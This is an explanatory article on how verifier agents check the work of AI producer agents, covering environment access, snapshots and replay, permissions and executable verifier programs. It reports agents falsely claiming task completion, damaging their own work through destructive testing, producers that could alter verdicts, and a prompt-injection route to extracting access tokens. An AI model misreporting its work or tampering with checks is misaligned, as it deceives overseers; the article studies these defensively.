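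The results in *AJ-Bench* also don't quite support its claim that judges with tools consistently outperform the best judges without them. Gemini 3 Pro without tools scored 75.1, which is above GPT-5-mini with tools in the main comparison and about two points below DeepSeek with tools. GPT-5-mini at medium effort would score slightly higher than Gemini, but by less than the scores vary between runs. Still, GPT-5-mini with tools beat every judge without them except Gemini, including GPT-5 (61.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (66.8), which is impressive for a small model. Tools made up for a good deal of the difference in model strength, but a strong enough model without tools could match a weaker one that had them.

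The researchers tried four more models on a subset of the tasks. Tools helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose score on files dropped from 69.8 to 62.7. All the models in the main comparison date from 2025, so the absolute scores are probably out of date. Verifiers still seem to benefit from seeing more than the producer's account, since Sanayei and colleagues found a large advantage with a 2026 model.

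Access to the environment can't prevent every error. Most of DeepSeek's remaining mistakes came from misreading what a tool returned or drawing the wrong conclusion from correct evidence, and only a minority came from failing to use a necessary tool. In one case, the producer was supposed to fix a bug in a computer-vision program but had added an unrelated line. The judge read the whole file but focused on the code around that line, and never examined the layer whose wrong input size was causing the bug.

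### Code review with and without the repository

OpenAI made a similar comparison with code reviewers. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) notes that most earlier attempts gave the model just the changed lines, sometimes with a little surrounding code. This makes reviews fast, but the reviewer often can't tell how the change interacts with the rest of the program. If a function now returns nothing where it used to return an empty list, the changed lines may look fine while a caller in another file crashes.

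The team had people assess review comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it made many high-impact comments but also raised many false alarms. When the reviewer could search the whole repository and run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Changing the instructions usually involves a tradeoff, because a reviewer told to report everything finds more bugs but also raises more false alarms. Access to the repository and the ability to run code improved both, presumably because the reviewer could test a suspicion before reporting it. GPT-5-Codex, a version with extra training for code review, did better still.

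The comparison doesn't separate the value of reading the repository from the value of running code. The assessments are also less reliable than test results. In a talk also called *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz says that even very experienced engineers found it hard to tell whether a comment on someone else's code was correct. She describes cases in her own code where she first thought a comment was wrong and discovered only after an hour of investigation that it was right.

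### VeriCUA: exploring the machine after the task

The verifier most clearly needs access when the producer operates a computer or phone through its screen, because the screen often doesn't show whether a change lasted. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) describes a verifier for such agents that starts when the producer's attempt has ended. In the tests with phone apps, the harness saved a snapshot of the device at that point and kept a record of the apps' storage from before the attempt.

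VeriCUA first explores the machine to learn which apps, folders and databases exist, then turns the instruction into a list of requirements. Without exploring first, it might look for a note in a folder the app doesn't use. It checks the requirements one by one, either through the screen or by reading files and databases, and uses the results to decide where to look next. Finally, a program with fixed rules determines the verdict.

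The rules distinguish attested evidence, which is an observation of the state, from asserted evidence, which is the producer's own record of its intentions or claims. A "task complete" message is asserted evidence, as is a screenshot taken before the action being checked. Asserted evidence can help the verifier decide where to look, but it can never establish that the producer met a requirement. To confirm that a requirement was met when it has live access, VeriCUA needs at least one reading from something that persists, such as a file. To refute it, VeriCUA needs two separate checks. If it can do neither, it abstains.

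The researchers compared VeriCUA with two other methods, all using Gemini 3 Flash. In one, a judge saw the instruction and the final screenshot. In the other, the model wrote a checking script for each task, with full access to the device but without VeriCUA's initial exploration. Each benchmark's official checker provided the reference verdicts, and an abstention counted as a rejection.

| Tasks | Measure | Final screenshot | Generated script | VeriCUA |
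|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone apps | Accuracy | 78.4% | 82.4% | 90.5% |
| | False acceptances | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% |
| Desktop programs | Accuracy | 73.4% | 75.9% | 79.5% |
| | False acceptances | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% |
| Scientific software | Accuracy | 71.6% | 76.9% | 86.4% |
| | False acceptances | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% |

The script's results again show that access to the environment is not enough. On the scientific software, producers succeeded in about 24% of attempts, so a verifier that rejected every attempt would have been right about 76% of the time, nearly the same accuracy as the script. Scripts written without first looking at the application could query the wrong places.

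One experiment measured the value of reading stored state by testing VeriCUA on the phone tasks, first with only the screen and then with files and databases too. Access to stored state raised the share of attempts on which it reached a decision from 45% to 82%, and its overall accuracy from 77% to 90.5%. The number of false acceptances remained at three. Every additional correct decision that came from code-based checks relied on a file or an app's stored data.

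In one of these attempts, the user asked for a single video, but the agent recorded three clips and reported success. Both other methods accepted this, but VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media storage. In another, the agent queued some tracks in the requested order. Both other methods rejected its work, though the playback database confirmed the order. Across the three environments, VeriCUA rejected about 80% of false reports of completion.

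A stronger model did not make up for the lack of this access. Replacing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the screenshot judge's accuracy on phone tasks only from 78.4% to 79.7%, far below VeriCUA with the weaker model. Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on 1,019 recordings of computer use that people had labelled, where it had no machine to explore. It was right on 87.2%, compared with 87.0% for a single call to the same model. On the 284 hardest recordings, VeriCUA was right on 70.4% and the single call on 57.0%, but a single call to Claude Opus 4.8 reached 69.7%. On the full set, Opus did better than VeriCUA, with 89.7%. So when the evidence is fixed, a stronger model can replace most of the searching. VeriCUA's clearest advantage came from finding evidence that wasn't in the recording.

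The official checkers may favor VeriCUA somewhat, since they also determine success by reading stored state. They also make mistakes. According to the paper, about 18 of the 28 desktop attempts counted as wrongly accepted by VeriCUA had actually succeeded, and the checker had failed them in error. VeriCUA's caution also has drawbacks. It abstained on 18% to 30% of attempts, and in the first set of phone tasks it took 97 seconds per attempt, compared with 60 for the generated script.

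### Where access adds little

A verifier has the least need for access to the producer's environment when the work includes the evidence for its own correctness. A written mathematical proof, for example, is supposed to contain everything a reader needs to judge it, apart from the results it cites. If a step doesn't follow, a careful reader can find the gap by reading the proof.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's system for mathematical research. Its agents write their work to a shared file system, and several reviewer agents must all approve each report before the system can mark it as finished. The reviewers keep their context from one round to the next. The mathematician Marc Lackenby gave the system an open problem about finite groups. One agent wrote a proof, and a reviewer found a flaw in it. Lackenby thought the rejected draft's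 strategy was clever, and the reviewer's criticism made him realise that he knew how to fill the gap. The system then wrote up a complete proof. The reviewer helped by making a precise objection to the argument, which in principle it could have done from the text alone.

Even so, Zheng and colleagues gave their reviewers tools to check references and program output as well as the logic. Research reports often depend on a theorem from another paper or on a computer search through thousands of cases. The text alone is enough to check a self-contained argument, but to verify the theorem or the search, a reviewer has to open the paper or run the program.

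A record can also replace the environment if it is complete enough. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) reconstructs a customer's shopping cart by applying the successful tool results from the transcript in order. This works if every change to the cart goes through a tool whose results the harness records. The same method would not work for the shop's database if the website kept adding orders during the merge.

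Other questions can't be answered from the environment, even with full access to it. The e-commerce evaluation uses the catalogue, the tool log and the reconstructed cart to check what the agent retrieved and changed, and uses a judge only for matters like the meaning or quality of what the agent told the customer. Similarly, Trębacz writes that a code reviewer with the full repository still doesn't know the developer's specific intentions and often lacks the full environment, so it has to make "calculated guesses".

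Once the verifier has good access, most of its remaining disagreements with human annotators can be about how to interpret the criteria. Sanayei and colleagues examined all 65 criteria on which their verifier and the annotators disagreed, and in 62 the dispute was about the criterion's meaning rather than the evidence. Most often, the verifier had applied the wording more strictly than the annotators.

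*AJ-Bench* includes a case where the judge was more lenient than the official checker. The task was to move all files with duplicate content to a separate folder, and the producer moved only one file from each pair. The judge found all seven pairs and saw what the producer had done. It considered whether "all files" included both copies, decided that the producer's reading was defensible, and accepted the work. The official checker required both copies to be moved.

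The shop's verifier could face the same difficulty. Suppose two branches of a company share an e-mail address but order separately. The database contains both records and all their orders, but it doesn't show whether the shop counts them as one customer or two. The verifier can list such pairs and ask the shop, which is more useful than running another query.

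## How can two agents share an environment without spoiling each other's work?

A verifier that can run programs in the producer's environment can also break things there. The most informative checks involve using the product, which usually changes something. For example, submitting a form adds a record, and testing a backup system may overwrite the last good backup.

Zhang and colleagues describe two runs in which an agent spoiled its own work by testing it. The task, git-multibranch, was to set up a server for Git, the system most programmers use to track versions of their code. The server had two branches, main and dev, and a website had to show the current page from each. To connect the branches to the website, the agent installed a hook, a script the server runs whenever someone pushes (uploads) new content.

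In one run, the harness told Qwen3.7-Max at the start to run its work before finishing. The agent tested the server, then deleted the whole repository to prepare for another test. This also removed the hook. The agent rebuilt both, but the server failed the official test. Without the instruction, the same model only reset the branches, and the server passed.

In the other run, the harness asked Kimi-K2.7-Code to recheck its work by using it the way a user would. The agent added test lines to the pages on both branches, pushed them and saw the server deploy them, but it left the test lines on the live pages and failed. In the comparison run, the model put the required text back before it finished.

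Both examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how often testing does damage. Both were also self-checks, but a separate verifier working on the same machine could make either mistake, and it would have less information than the producer about what is safe to delete.

The instructions for the study's separate critic are meant to prevent this. The critic must not modify, move, delete, rename, regenerate or reset any part of the deliverable, or commit anything to Git. It may write throwaway probes, but only in `/tmp`, a temporary folder outside the workspace. In one case, the producer had rewritten an old COBOL program in Python. The critic put an unusually short transaction into a copy under `/tmp`, ran both programs there, and found that the Python version's accounts file was one byte too long. The producer later tested its repair by writing the same transaction over the project's real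 input file.

The rule is harder to follow with the Git server, because testing the hook requires pushing something. The same instructions also tell the critic to use interactive features and confirm that the state changes. To follow the rule and still run these tests, the critic needs a disposable copy of the environment.

### Four ways to give the verifier access

The harness can let the verifier into the producer's live workspace, copy the producer's machine, replay the recorded actions on a new machine, or rebuild the product from its repository. These arrangements give the verifier different parts of the producer's environment:

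| | Live workspace | Snapshot or fork | Replay | Clean rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running processes | Present | Present if the copy includes memory | Restarted by the recorded commands | Only those the setup instructions start |
| Uncommitted files | Present | Present | Recreated | Missing |
| Outside services | Connected | Shared with the original, or cut off | Receive the same requests again | Missing unless someone connects them |
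| Time-dependent data | Current | Fixed at the time of the copy | May come out differently | May come out differently |
| Faults it is best at exposing | Problems with real outside services | Problems that only a destructive test reveals | Results that depended on luck or unrecorded steps | Dependencies the producer never declared |

### Working in the live workspace

Zhang and colleagues used this arrangement. Their critic returns its verdict to the harness as structured text, and the harness passes any objection to the producer as a message.

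A verifier working in the live workspace tests what the user will get, including its connections to other systems. If a shop's website has the wrong password for its payment provider, the verifier can discover this there, but not in a copy without that connection.

The main drawback is that every probe may leave something behind. When Zhang and colleagues assigned several critics to the same delivery, the critics worked one after another in the same sandbox. They didn't see each other's assessments, but a later critic could still encounter files or processes that an earlier one had left.

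A live workspace also contains everything the producer installed along the way, so a reviewer who tests the product there may not notice that it wouldn't run anywhere else.

### Copying the machine

A snapshot is a saved state of a machine, and a fork is a second machine that starts from a snapshot and runs separately. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers both. To take a snapshot, the system waits for current commands to finish and freezes the processes in the sandbox. It saves their memory and the file system, records how far the agent has got in its sequence of requests to outside services, and resumes the processes.

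A verifier working on a fork of the Git server's machine could push test pages, delete the repository or kill the web server to see whether it restarts, without affecting the original. If a probe ruins the fork, the harness can start another from the same snapshot. *DeltaBox* (2026) describes how to fork one frozen sandbox into several, each with a private view of the files. Several verifiers could then work at once without seeing each other's changes.

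Outside services are the difficult part. Suppose an agent corrects records in a remote database and writes a local report of what it changed. If the harness restores only the local machine, the report disappears but the changes to the database remain. Planarian solves this for a return to an earlier state by saving the values before each change so it can restore them. It rejects requests that it can't reverse, and the prototype can reverse only database commands.

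A fork creates a different problem, because two machines would be changing one database. Planarian therefore cuts the forked machine off from the database unless the database can branch too. If the shop's database ran on a separate server, the verifier would have the producer's script and logs but no orders to count. It would need its own copy of the database or a read-only connection.

Taking snapshots probably doesn't add enough time to be a serious obstacle. With Planarian, taking one after every tool call added about 1% to the completion time on nine system-administration tasks, compared with 20% for full copies. Planarian is built for agents and users who want to undo mistakes. A review loop would need only one snapshot per round, rather than one after every tool call.

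### Replaying the recorded actions

In a replay, the harness restores the starting state, executes the producer's recorded actions in order, and gives the resulting machine to the verifier. *AJ-Bench* used this method to test judges on attempts that other agents had made. Replay needs only the starting state and the recorded actions, so it works after the original machine is gone.

A replay can also stop between any two actions. If the shop had asked for a backup before any deletions, the verifier could stop just before the first deletion and check that the backup was complete.

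The same actions don't always produce the same state, though. *AJ-Bench* excluded office tasks with unstable screens, such as those where a feedback window might pop up, and kept only tasks that ended in the same state on repeated runs. It also excluded searches about shopping and travel, because prices and web addresses change quickly. The advantage it measured for judges with tools therefore comes from tasks chosen for being reproducible.

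Replaying actions that affect the outside world can do harm. If the producer sent an e-mail to every customer, a replay would send it again, so the harness has to replace the mail service with a stand-in. When a harmless replay ends in a different state from the original, the difference is useful evidence, because the first result may have depended on timing, on a download that has since changed, or on something missing from the record.

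### Rebuilding from the repository

For a clean rebuild, the harness starts a minimal machine, fetches the committed code, installs the packages the project declares, and follows the project's instructions for starting it. Suppose the producer got a program working by installing a missing library by hand and never added it to the project's declared packages. The program will run in the live workspace, on a fork, and in a replay, which repeats the manual installation, but it will fail in a clean rebuild.

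This fault seems to be common. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, gave Claude Code, Codex and Gemini Code Assist 50 programming tasks in each of four languages. They told the agents to write for a clean machine with only the language's basic tools and to declare every package. The share of projects that ran on the first attempt ranged from 18% for Claude in Java to 96% for Claude in JavaScript. In C++, 32 of Claude's 50 projects failed at first, 28 of them because they needed a system library that the machine didn't have.

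The failures were easy to repair once the agents saw the error messages. Claude fixed all 28 of those projects, and with up to ten rounds of repair, each agent got at least 94% of its projects running in every language. The first-attempt figures partly reflect the researchers' decision to leave out common libraries such as OpenSSL, which many developers' computers already have.

An earlier study, *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (2025), found that 31.7% of agent-written projects failed in a clean environment. People also publish code without listing everything it needs to run. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a study in which over 90% of published Jupyter notebooks, files that combine code with its results, did not document their external dependencies.

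A later rebuild may also produce a slightly different program unless the project specifies the exact version of every installed package. Packages depend on other packages, so in the JavaScript projects that Vangala and Malik tested, the package manager installed on average about 11 times as many packages as the agent had declared.

A verifier learns little from a clean rebuild when the deliverable is a changed state rather than a program. For example, the repository for the shop's merge would contain the script but not the merged customer records. For a web application, it would be sensible to run harmless checks in the live workspace and destructive ones on a fork, and to do a clean rebuild before release.

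### Who may change what

When both agents can reach the same environment, the harness has to decide what each may do there. This division of rights would suit most review loops:

| | Producer | Verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Deliverable | Read and write | Read |
| Official acceptance tests | Read at most | Read and run |
| Producer's own tests | Read and write | Read and run |
| Verifier's probes | Read, once a finding refers to them | Read and write, in a separate folder |
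| Verdict | Read | Submit to the harness |
| Messages | Write its own, read the verifier's | Write its own, read the producer's |
| Accounts on outside services | Whatever the task requires | Read-only or test accounts |

The verifier's verdict should go straight to the harness, as it does in the design by Zhang and colleagues. If the verifier wrote "passed" or "failed" to a file in the shared workspace, the producer could change it, by accident or on purpose. Messages between agents can also be overwritten if they share a file. In Rajasekaran's application builder, one agent could reply in the file the other had written, which is convenient but lets either agent overwrite the other's text. Giving each agent its own message file avoids this.

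Telling the verifier not to touch the deliverable works only if it follows the instruction. The operating system can enforce the rule if the verifier runs under a separate user account that can read the workspace but write only to the probe folder. This occasionally causes false alarms, because many programs write temporary files next to their code and fail when they can't. Running such programs in a writable copy of the workspace solves the problem.

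Credentials, such as passwords and access tokens, need separate treatment. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's service for hosting agents, in which the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the access tokens. Anyone who planted a misleading instruction where Claude would read it could obtain the tokens by getting Claude to look them up in its own environment. Anthropic moved the tokens out of the sandbox, and for many services a proxy now finds the credential for the agent's session and makes the request on the agent's behalf. With such a proxy, a harness could let the producer change a database and the verifier only read it, even if both worked in the same sandbox.

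Hiding a token from an agent doesn't limit what the agent can do with it. Anthropic's service connects the sandbox to the Git repository during setup, so an agent can push changes without seeing the token. A verifier working in that sandbox could presumably push changes too, unless something else stopped it.

Forks also copy any passwords stored on the machine. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a safer approach for the permissions its own system manages. At every fork, the system rechecks them, drops any that have expired or been revoked, and gives the copy reduced rights.

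### Keeping both agents on the same version

A verdict applies only to the version the verifier checked. If the producer keeps working during the review, the verifier may approve a file that has since changed. The simplest solution is for the producer to wait until the review is finished.

Waiting isn't enough if the work changes after the review. In the standard design by Zhang and colleagues, the critic reviews the work once. If it objects, the producer revises the work and the harness accepts the next delivery without another review.

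Their designs with more rounds handle this better. The critic receives its earlier checklist but has to repeat the failed probes on the current state, whatever the producer says it fixed. It also rechecks the most important items that passed, because a repair can break something else.

If the producer doesn't wait for the review to finish, both agents need a label for the version under review. Git gives every commit an identifier, which is enough for work that consists only of committed code. The identifier doesn't cover uncommitted files, installed packages, running processes or database contents.

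Planarian's snapshots cover more, combining the saved memory, the files and the position in the sequence of outside requests. Each has its own identifier and counts as valid only if the system captured every part. A harness could attach this identifier to each verdict and reject work with a different one.

This label relies on Planarian's assumption that nobody else changes the part of the outside service that the agent uses. But the shop's customers keep placing orders during the merge, so the verifier may count more orders than the producer did even if neither made a mistake. The verifier can avoid a false finding by counting only orders placed before the merge.

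### Why parallel agents get separate copies

Developers often run several producer agents at once and usually give each one its own copy of the files. Otherwise one agent might overwrite another's edits, or test a mixture of two unfinished changes and look for a bug that neither change contains.

The lightest kind of copy is a Git worktree, an extra working folder that belongs to the same repository but has its own branch. In an example from Ubuntu's *How to use workshops with AI agents*, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot each build the same small web application. They share one container, but each has its own worktree. A third agent then reads both versions and combines the best parts in a third worktree.

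Worktrees separate the files under version control, but not the rest of the machine. Two agents in one container can still compete for the same network port or install conflicting packages. The guide warns that if every worktree had its own copy of the container's definition and lock files, the copies would interfere with each other. Worktrees don't protect against a careless agent either. The guide's setup switches off the agents' safeguards and relies on the container to protect the rest of the computer, which leaves each agent free to edit the other's folder.

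Separate containers or machines prevent this too. *Don't Build Agents, Build Environments* (Husain, 2026) summarises a talk by Adam Azzam of Modal, which sells sandboxes. Agents may work for hours or days, change their environment's dependencies, and run unreviewed code that can crash the machine. Giving each agent its own machine can still be fast. The company Ramp prepares a machine image every 30 minutes with everything installed, and a new agent takes a ready machine, fetches the latest code and starts work in under a second.

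Producers working in parallel can each have a separate environment and share it with their own verifier. Two producers doing different work don't need to change the same files, while a producer and its verifier are concerned with the same work. The third agent in Ubuntu's example likewise reads two worktrees but writes to its own.

### Sharing the environment without sharing the reasoning

A verifier can take over the producer's environment only if that environment outlasts the producer's session. Anthropic's hosting service originally kept the agent's harness, log and workspace in one container, so a session was lost if the container failed. The harness now runs outside the container and sends it commands as it would to any other tool, and the log is stored separately.

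Anthropic says that agents can pass containers to one another because no container belongs to a particular agent. A producer could therefore finish its session and leave its container to a verifier that starts with an empty context. However, Anthropic guarantees only that the log lasts. If a container fails, the service can create a new one from a standard recipe, but any work saved only in the old one may be lost.

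A verifier can take over the producer's machine without seeing the producer's conversation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, only some of the critics received the producer's messages and reasoning, and seeing the reasoning didn't consistently improve the results. The reasoning can show a verifier where the producer skipped a check, but it can also lead the verifier to accept the producer's interpretation of the task. Zhang and colleagues therefore instruct critics who see the reasoning to treat every claim as a hypothesis and try to disprove it.

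A verifier that starts with a fresh context can still see some of the producer's reasoning, because code comments, commit messages and notes in the workspace record what the producer believed it was doing. A harness could remove the notes from the verifier's copy, but the comments are usually part of the deliverable, and the verifier should check whether they are true.

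## Should the verifier judge the work itself or write a program that does?

The shop's verifier found the stranded orders by running a query once. If the shop merges its customer records every month, it could save that query and a few other checks as a program, then run it after each merge without an agent. A program that inspects work and returns pass or fail is an executable verifier. Benchmarks have used handwritten ones for years, but most everyday tasks don't have one, so researchers have begun to ask whether agents can write them.

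### What a program gains and gives up

A program runs much faster than an agent. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProofBench*, compared the two on tasks in copies of four web services, including Slack and the file-sharing service Box. The median check took 0.58 seconds with a program and 20.69 seconds with an agent that investigated from scratch. Writing the program cost about 2 cents with the smaller of the two DeepSeek models they used and 8 cents with the larger. At the median, the program paid for itself after 12 uses with the smaller model and 10 with the larger. A review loop that checks a single task three times would rarely recover that cost.

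A program also normally gives the same verdict each time it checks the same state, while a model may not. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) audited the model that scores answers in MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of tool use. When the model scored identical input twice at the setting meant to minimise randomness, it changed its verdict on 72 of 500 tasks.

People can read a verifier program, find its mistake and correct it for every later use. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for the photo program darktable. An agent had correctly imported, tagged and rated three pictures, but the verifier failed four of the ten requirements because it looked for the tags in the wrong database file. Changing the queries fixed all four. But a faulty program repeats its mistake on every attempt until somebody notices. Here, an LLM judge's disagreement with the program exposed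 the error.

The main drawback of a program is that it tests only the conditions its author wrote down, so it can't follow up on something odd. Zhang, Bai and colleagues found an official checker for a data-processing task that compared five totals but did not check which customer each transaction belonged to. It gave full marks to a result that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer". An agent that opened the table would probably have noticed. It is hard to measure how often agents catch faults nobody foresaw, because researchers usually score verdicts against requirements listed in advance.

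### Which is more accurate?

The results in *OpenComputer*, published in May 2026, seem to favor programs. Its agents wrote verification programs for 33 desktop applications. On 120 attempted tasks, these programs matched human verdicts 113 times, compared with 95 for an LLM judge.

But the programs and the judge had different evidence. The programs read saved files, databases and the applications' internal state. The judge read the record of the producer's reasoning and actions, picked out the steps that mattered, and looked at screenshots of them. In one spreadsheet task, the producer typed two words into a single cell instead of two adjacent ones. The screenshot looks nearly right, but the workbook clearly shows the mistake. An agent with access to the workbook could have read the cells too, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of using a program instead of a judge from the effect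 of what each could read, which is large by itself.

The programs had other advantages. An automatic procedure had already compared them with an LLM judge on separate practice tasks and repaired many of their errors. Before those repairs, they agreed with the human verdicts 85.2% of the time, which is much closer to the judge's 79%. Wei and colleagues also left out 17 tasks that no program could fully check. For instance, only the picture may show whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right two boxes.

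*AgentProofBench* gives programs and fresh judges the same access to the state before and after the work. With equal access, the judges, which are agents that investigate the work, were more accurate. The benchmark measures balanced accuracy, the average of the percentage of correct attempts accepted and the percentage of faulty attempts rejected. Guessing scores 50. With the smaller DeepSeek model, the programs scored 92.1 on ordinary attempts and the judges scored 99.0. On a harder set, the programs scored 87.1 and the judges scored 96.2.

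The programs were better at catching faults in collections of items, such as a set of files with one missing. They wrongly accepted 3.5% of these faulty results, compared with 31.7% for the fresh judges. A program can easily check every item, while an agent may stop after a few. But the programs also accepted only 77.8% of the correct results, while the judges accepted 98.6%.

For a one-off task, a fresh investigation seems better, perhaps with a short script for anything that needs counting. Programs make more sense for recurring work, provided someone finds out how they go wrong.

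### One program, two mistakes

Suppose an agent writes this verifier for the shop's merge:

```python
def verify(before, after):
    orders_ok = all(o.customer in after.customers for o in after.orders)
    count_ok = len(after.orders) == len(before.orders)
    merge_ok = all(older in after.customers and newer not in after.customers
                   for older, newer in duplicates(before))
    return orders_ok and count_ok and merge_ok
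```

It checks that every order belongs to an existing customer, that the number of orders is unchanged, and that only the older record of each duplicate pair remains.

Suppose a producer assigns all 37 stranded orders to the first customer in the table. Those orders now belong to an existing customer, none has disappeared, and the duplicates are gone. The program therefore passes the work, although the shop would bill the wrong person 37 times. It checked whether each order belonged to an existing customer as a proxy for whether it belonged to the customer who placed it.

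Another producer keeps the newer record of each pair, because its address is more likely to be current, and moves every order correctly. The shop never said which record to keep, but the program fails this attempt because its author treated one way of merging the records as the only correct one.

Both mistakes are easy to fix. The program should check that each order belongs to the same person before and after the merge, and that exactly one record from each pair remains, no matter which.

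The second mistake seems to be very common in verifiers that agents write. Ning and colleagues examined 149 false rejections by 22 programs and traced 109 of them to how a value or identifier was represented.

### Why agents write verifiers that are too strict

*VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can write a verifier program, using 222 tasks from six existing benchmarks. The agent receives the instruction and environment that a producer would receive, along with the format its program must follow. It can make up its own attempts at the task to test a draft, but it does not see the reference solution, the official verifier or the attempts the researchers will use to score its program.

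There are 4,993 of these hidden attempts. The 1,566 correct ones include the reference solutions, versions with harmless changes, and solutions that take another route. The 3,427 faulty ones include unfinished work, near misses, work with damaging side effects, and attempts to trick the checker. The score is

score = A + R − 100

where A is the percentage of correct attempts accepted and R the percentage of faulty attempts rejected, each averaged over tasks. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same answer scores 0.

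Nineteen models wrote verifiers in the same harness. GPT-6 Astra came first with about 62, from accepting 67% of the correct attempts and rejecting 95% of the faulty ones. Claude Opus 4.8 followed with 54, and the weakest model scored 11. Every model rejected faulty work more reliably than it accepted correct work. The averages over all 19 models show where the trouble is:

| What the verifier checks | Tasks | Correct attempts accepted | Faulty attempts rejected | Best model's score |
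|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tools the producer called, and how | 95 | 79% | 86% | 85 |
| The producer's actions or the resulting state | 80 | 28% | 85% | 35 |
| A change to code | 47 | 40% | 91% | 77 |

On the state tasks, which are closest to the shop's merge, no model's verifiers accepted even half of the correct attempts.

The high rejection rates are partly misleading, because a verifier that rejects everything adds many false rejections. In records for nine of the models, verifiers that rejected every attempt at their task produced 88% to 96% of all false rejections. Such a program catches all faulty work but is useless because it also rejects all correct work. In a separate batch of 222 programs by GPT-6 Astra, around 70 rejected every attempt, while well over half accepted every correct attempt. The programs mostly either worked or failed completely, so anyone with a correct attempt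 can find the complete failures by running the programs on it.

Yin and colleagues read 16 faulty verifiers, chosen to explain failures rather than to show how common each error is. One verifier, for a credit card application, rejected all nine correct attempts because they used a harmless query missing from its list of permitted tools. Another had to recognise three office items in an order but didn't count headphones as one. A third rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the reference repair was in such a file.

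The agents' own tests exposed none of these errors. In half of the 16 cases, the agent tested only solutions that its mistaken rule allowed. In the other half, it never got a correct solution to pass but submitted the verifier anyway.

Setting GPT-6 Astra to reason for longer hardly changed its score. In one harness, it used up its allowance of test runs on 77 of 127 tasks, often before it had written any of the verifier, compared with 4 tasks at low effort. Yin and colleagues suggest reserving some runs for the finished program and testing it on permitted variations of a solution. They haven't measured whether this helps.

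### Telling the author what the program will see

An agent that writes a verifier in advance has to anticipate evidence that doesn't exist yet. *Veritas*, from November 2026, separates the task, the starting state, the trajectory and the final state. The agent writing the verifier gets the task and the starting state. The finished program later gets whatever the benchmark makes available. For customer-service tasks, this is the conversation with its tool calls, and the database before and after. For code, it is only the patched repository. An agent that overlooks the difference may write checks on a record that the program will never receive.

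Veritas is a harness that adds three things to OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent. The first is a list of the evidence the program will have. Every check must rest on something in the list, and the program's author must declare a requirement unchecked if nothing in the list can settle it. If comparing the starting and final states can settle a requirement, evidence from the trajectory may not override the result.

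One case shows why that order matters. A bank's agent was supposed to verify a customer's identity, which leaves a record in the database. The researchers deleted that step from a successful attempt but left the conversation, in which the customer gives her date of birth. The verifier from plain OpenCode accepted the conversation as proof. The one from Veritas looked for the database record and rejected the attempt.

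The second addition is a library of 19,603 rules from fields such as finance and airline operations, for obligations not stated in the task. The third is a set of nine principles, such as judging results rather than methods and making each check as loose as possible while still catching wrong work.

Under the principles, the author also can't accept an output just because it looks plausible. In one task, the producer had to write a function that locates damage in a metal plate from ultrasonic signals. The environment came with a placeholder that always answered "the centre". Plain OpenCode's verifier checked only that the answer was a point on the plate, so it passed the placeholder. The Veritas verifier altered the signals to simulate damage at three chosen points, then checked whether the function found them. Making inputs with known answers is a useful way to test a function when the answers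 for the real inputs are unknown.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared Veritas with seven ordinary harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured agreement with the official verdicts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement. They counted a missing verdict as wrong.

| Benchmark | Plain OpenCode | Best ordinary harness | Veritas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | 0.56 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
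| Code repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
| Scientific work (TB-Science) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Veritas's leads over the best ordinary harness are small for results from single runs. On the customer-service tasks, two runs of the same ordinary harness differed by more than Veritas's lead. With GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's harness did better than Veritas on all three benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Veritas's improvement over plain OpenCode and the effect of the principles are more convincing. Without the principles, the customer-service score fell from 0.79 to 0.25, because the agent used its extra information to write more checks and rejected more correct work.

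Even with the principles, the Veritas verifiers accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench. This result agrees with *VerifierBench*, but three people worked on both papers, so the two are not fully independent.

Handwritten verifiers tend to err in the other direction, by accepting incomplete work. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with carefully written checks, by removing one piece of the reference patch at a time. On 36 of 106 tasks, at least one incomplete patch still got full marks. The difference may arise because people who build a benchmark usually have a reference solution, so they notice at once if their verifier rejects it. An agent without a reference solution always has an example of failure, the untouched starting state, but has to solve the task itself to get an example of success.

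### Using the same program on a new starting state

A program saves money only if it still works when it is reused on changed data. In one *AgentProofBench* task, the agent must assign garden Plot B3 to Rashida in a project-management service and keep the plot's initial status. The initial status was "Active" when the agents wrote their verifiers, and the researchers then changed it to "Dormant". One program had stored the word "Active", so it rejected an attempt that correctly left the plot dormant and accepted one that made it active. A second program by the same model read the status from the starting state and judged every attempt correctly.

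Most programs were like the second one. Two DeepSeek models each wrote 96 verifiers for 48 groups of tasks. On the original starting state, 89 of one model's verifiers and 83 of the other's judged every attempt correctly. After the change, 83 and 80 of those, respectively, still did. An operator who tested the programs only on the original data would have missed the few errors that appeared.

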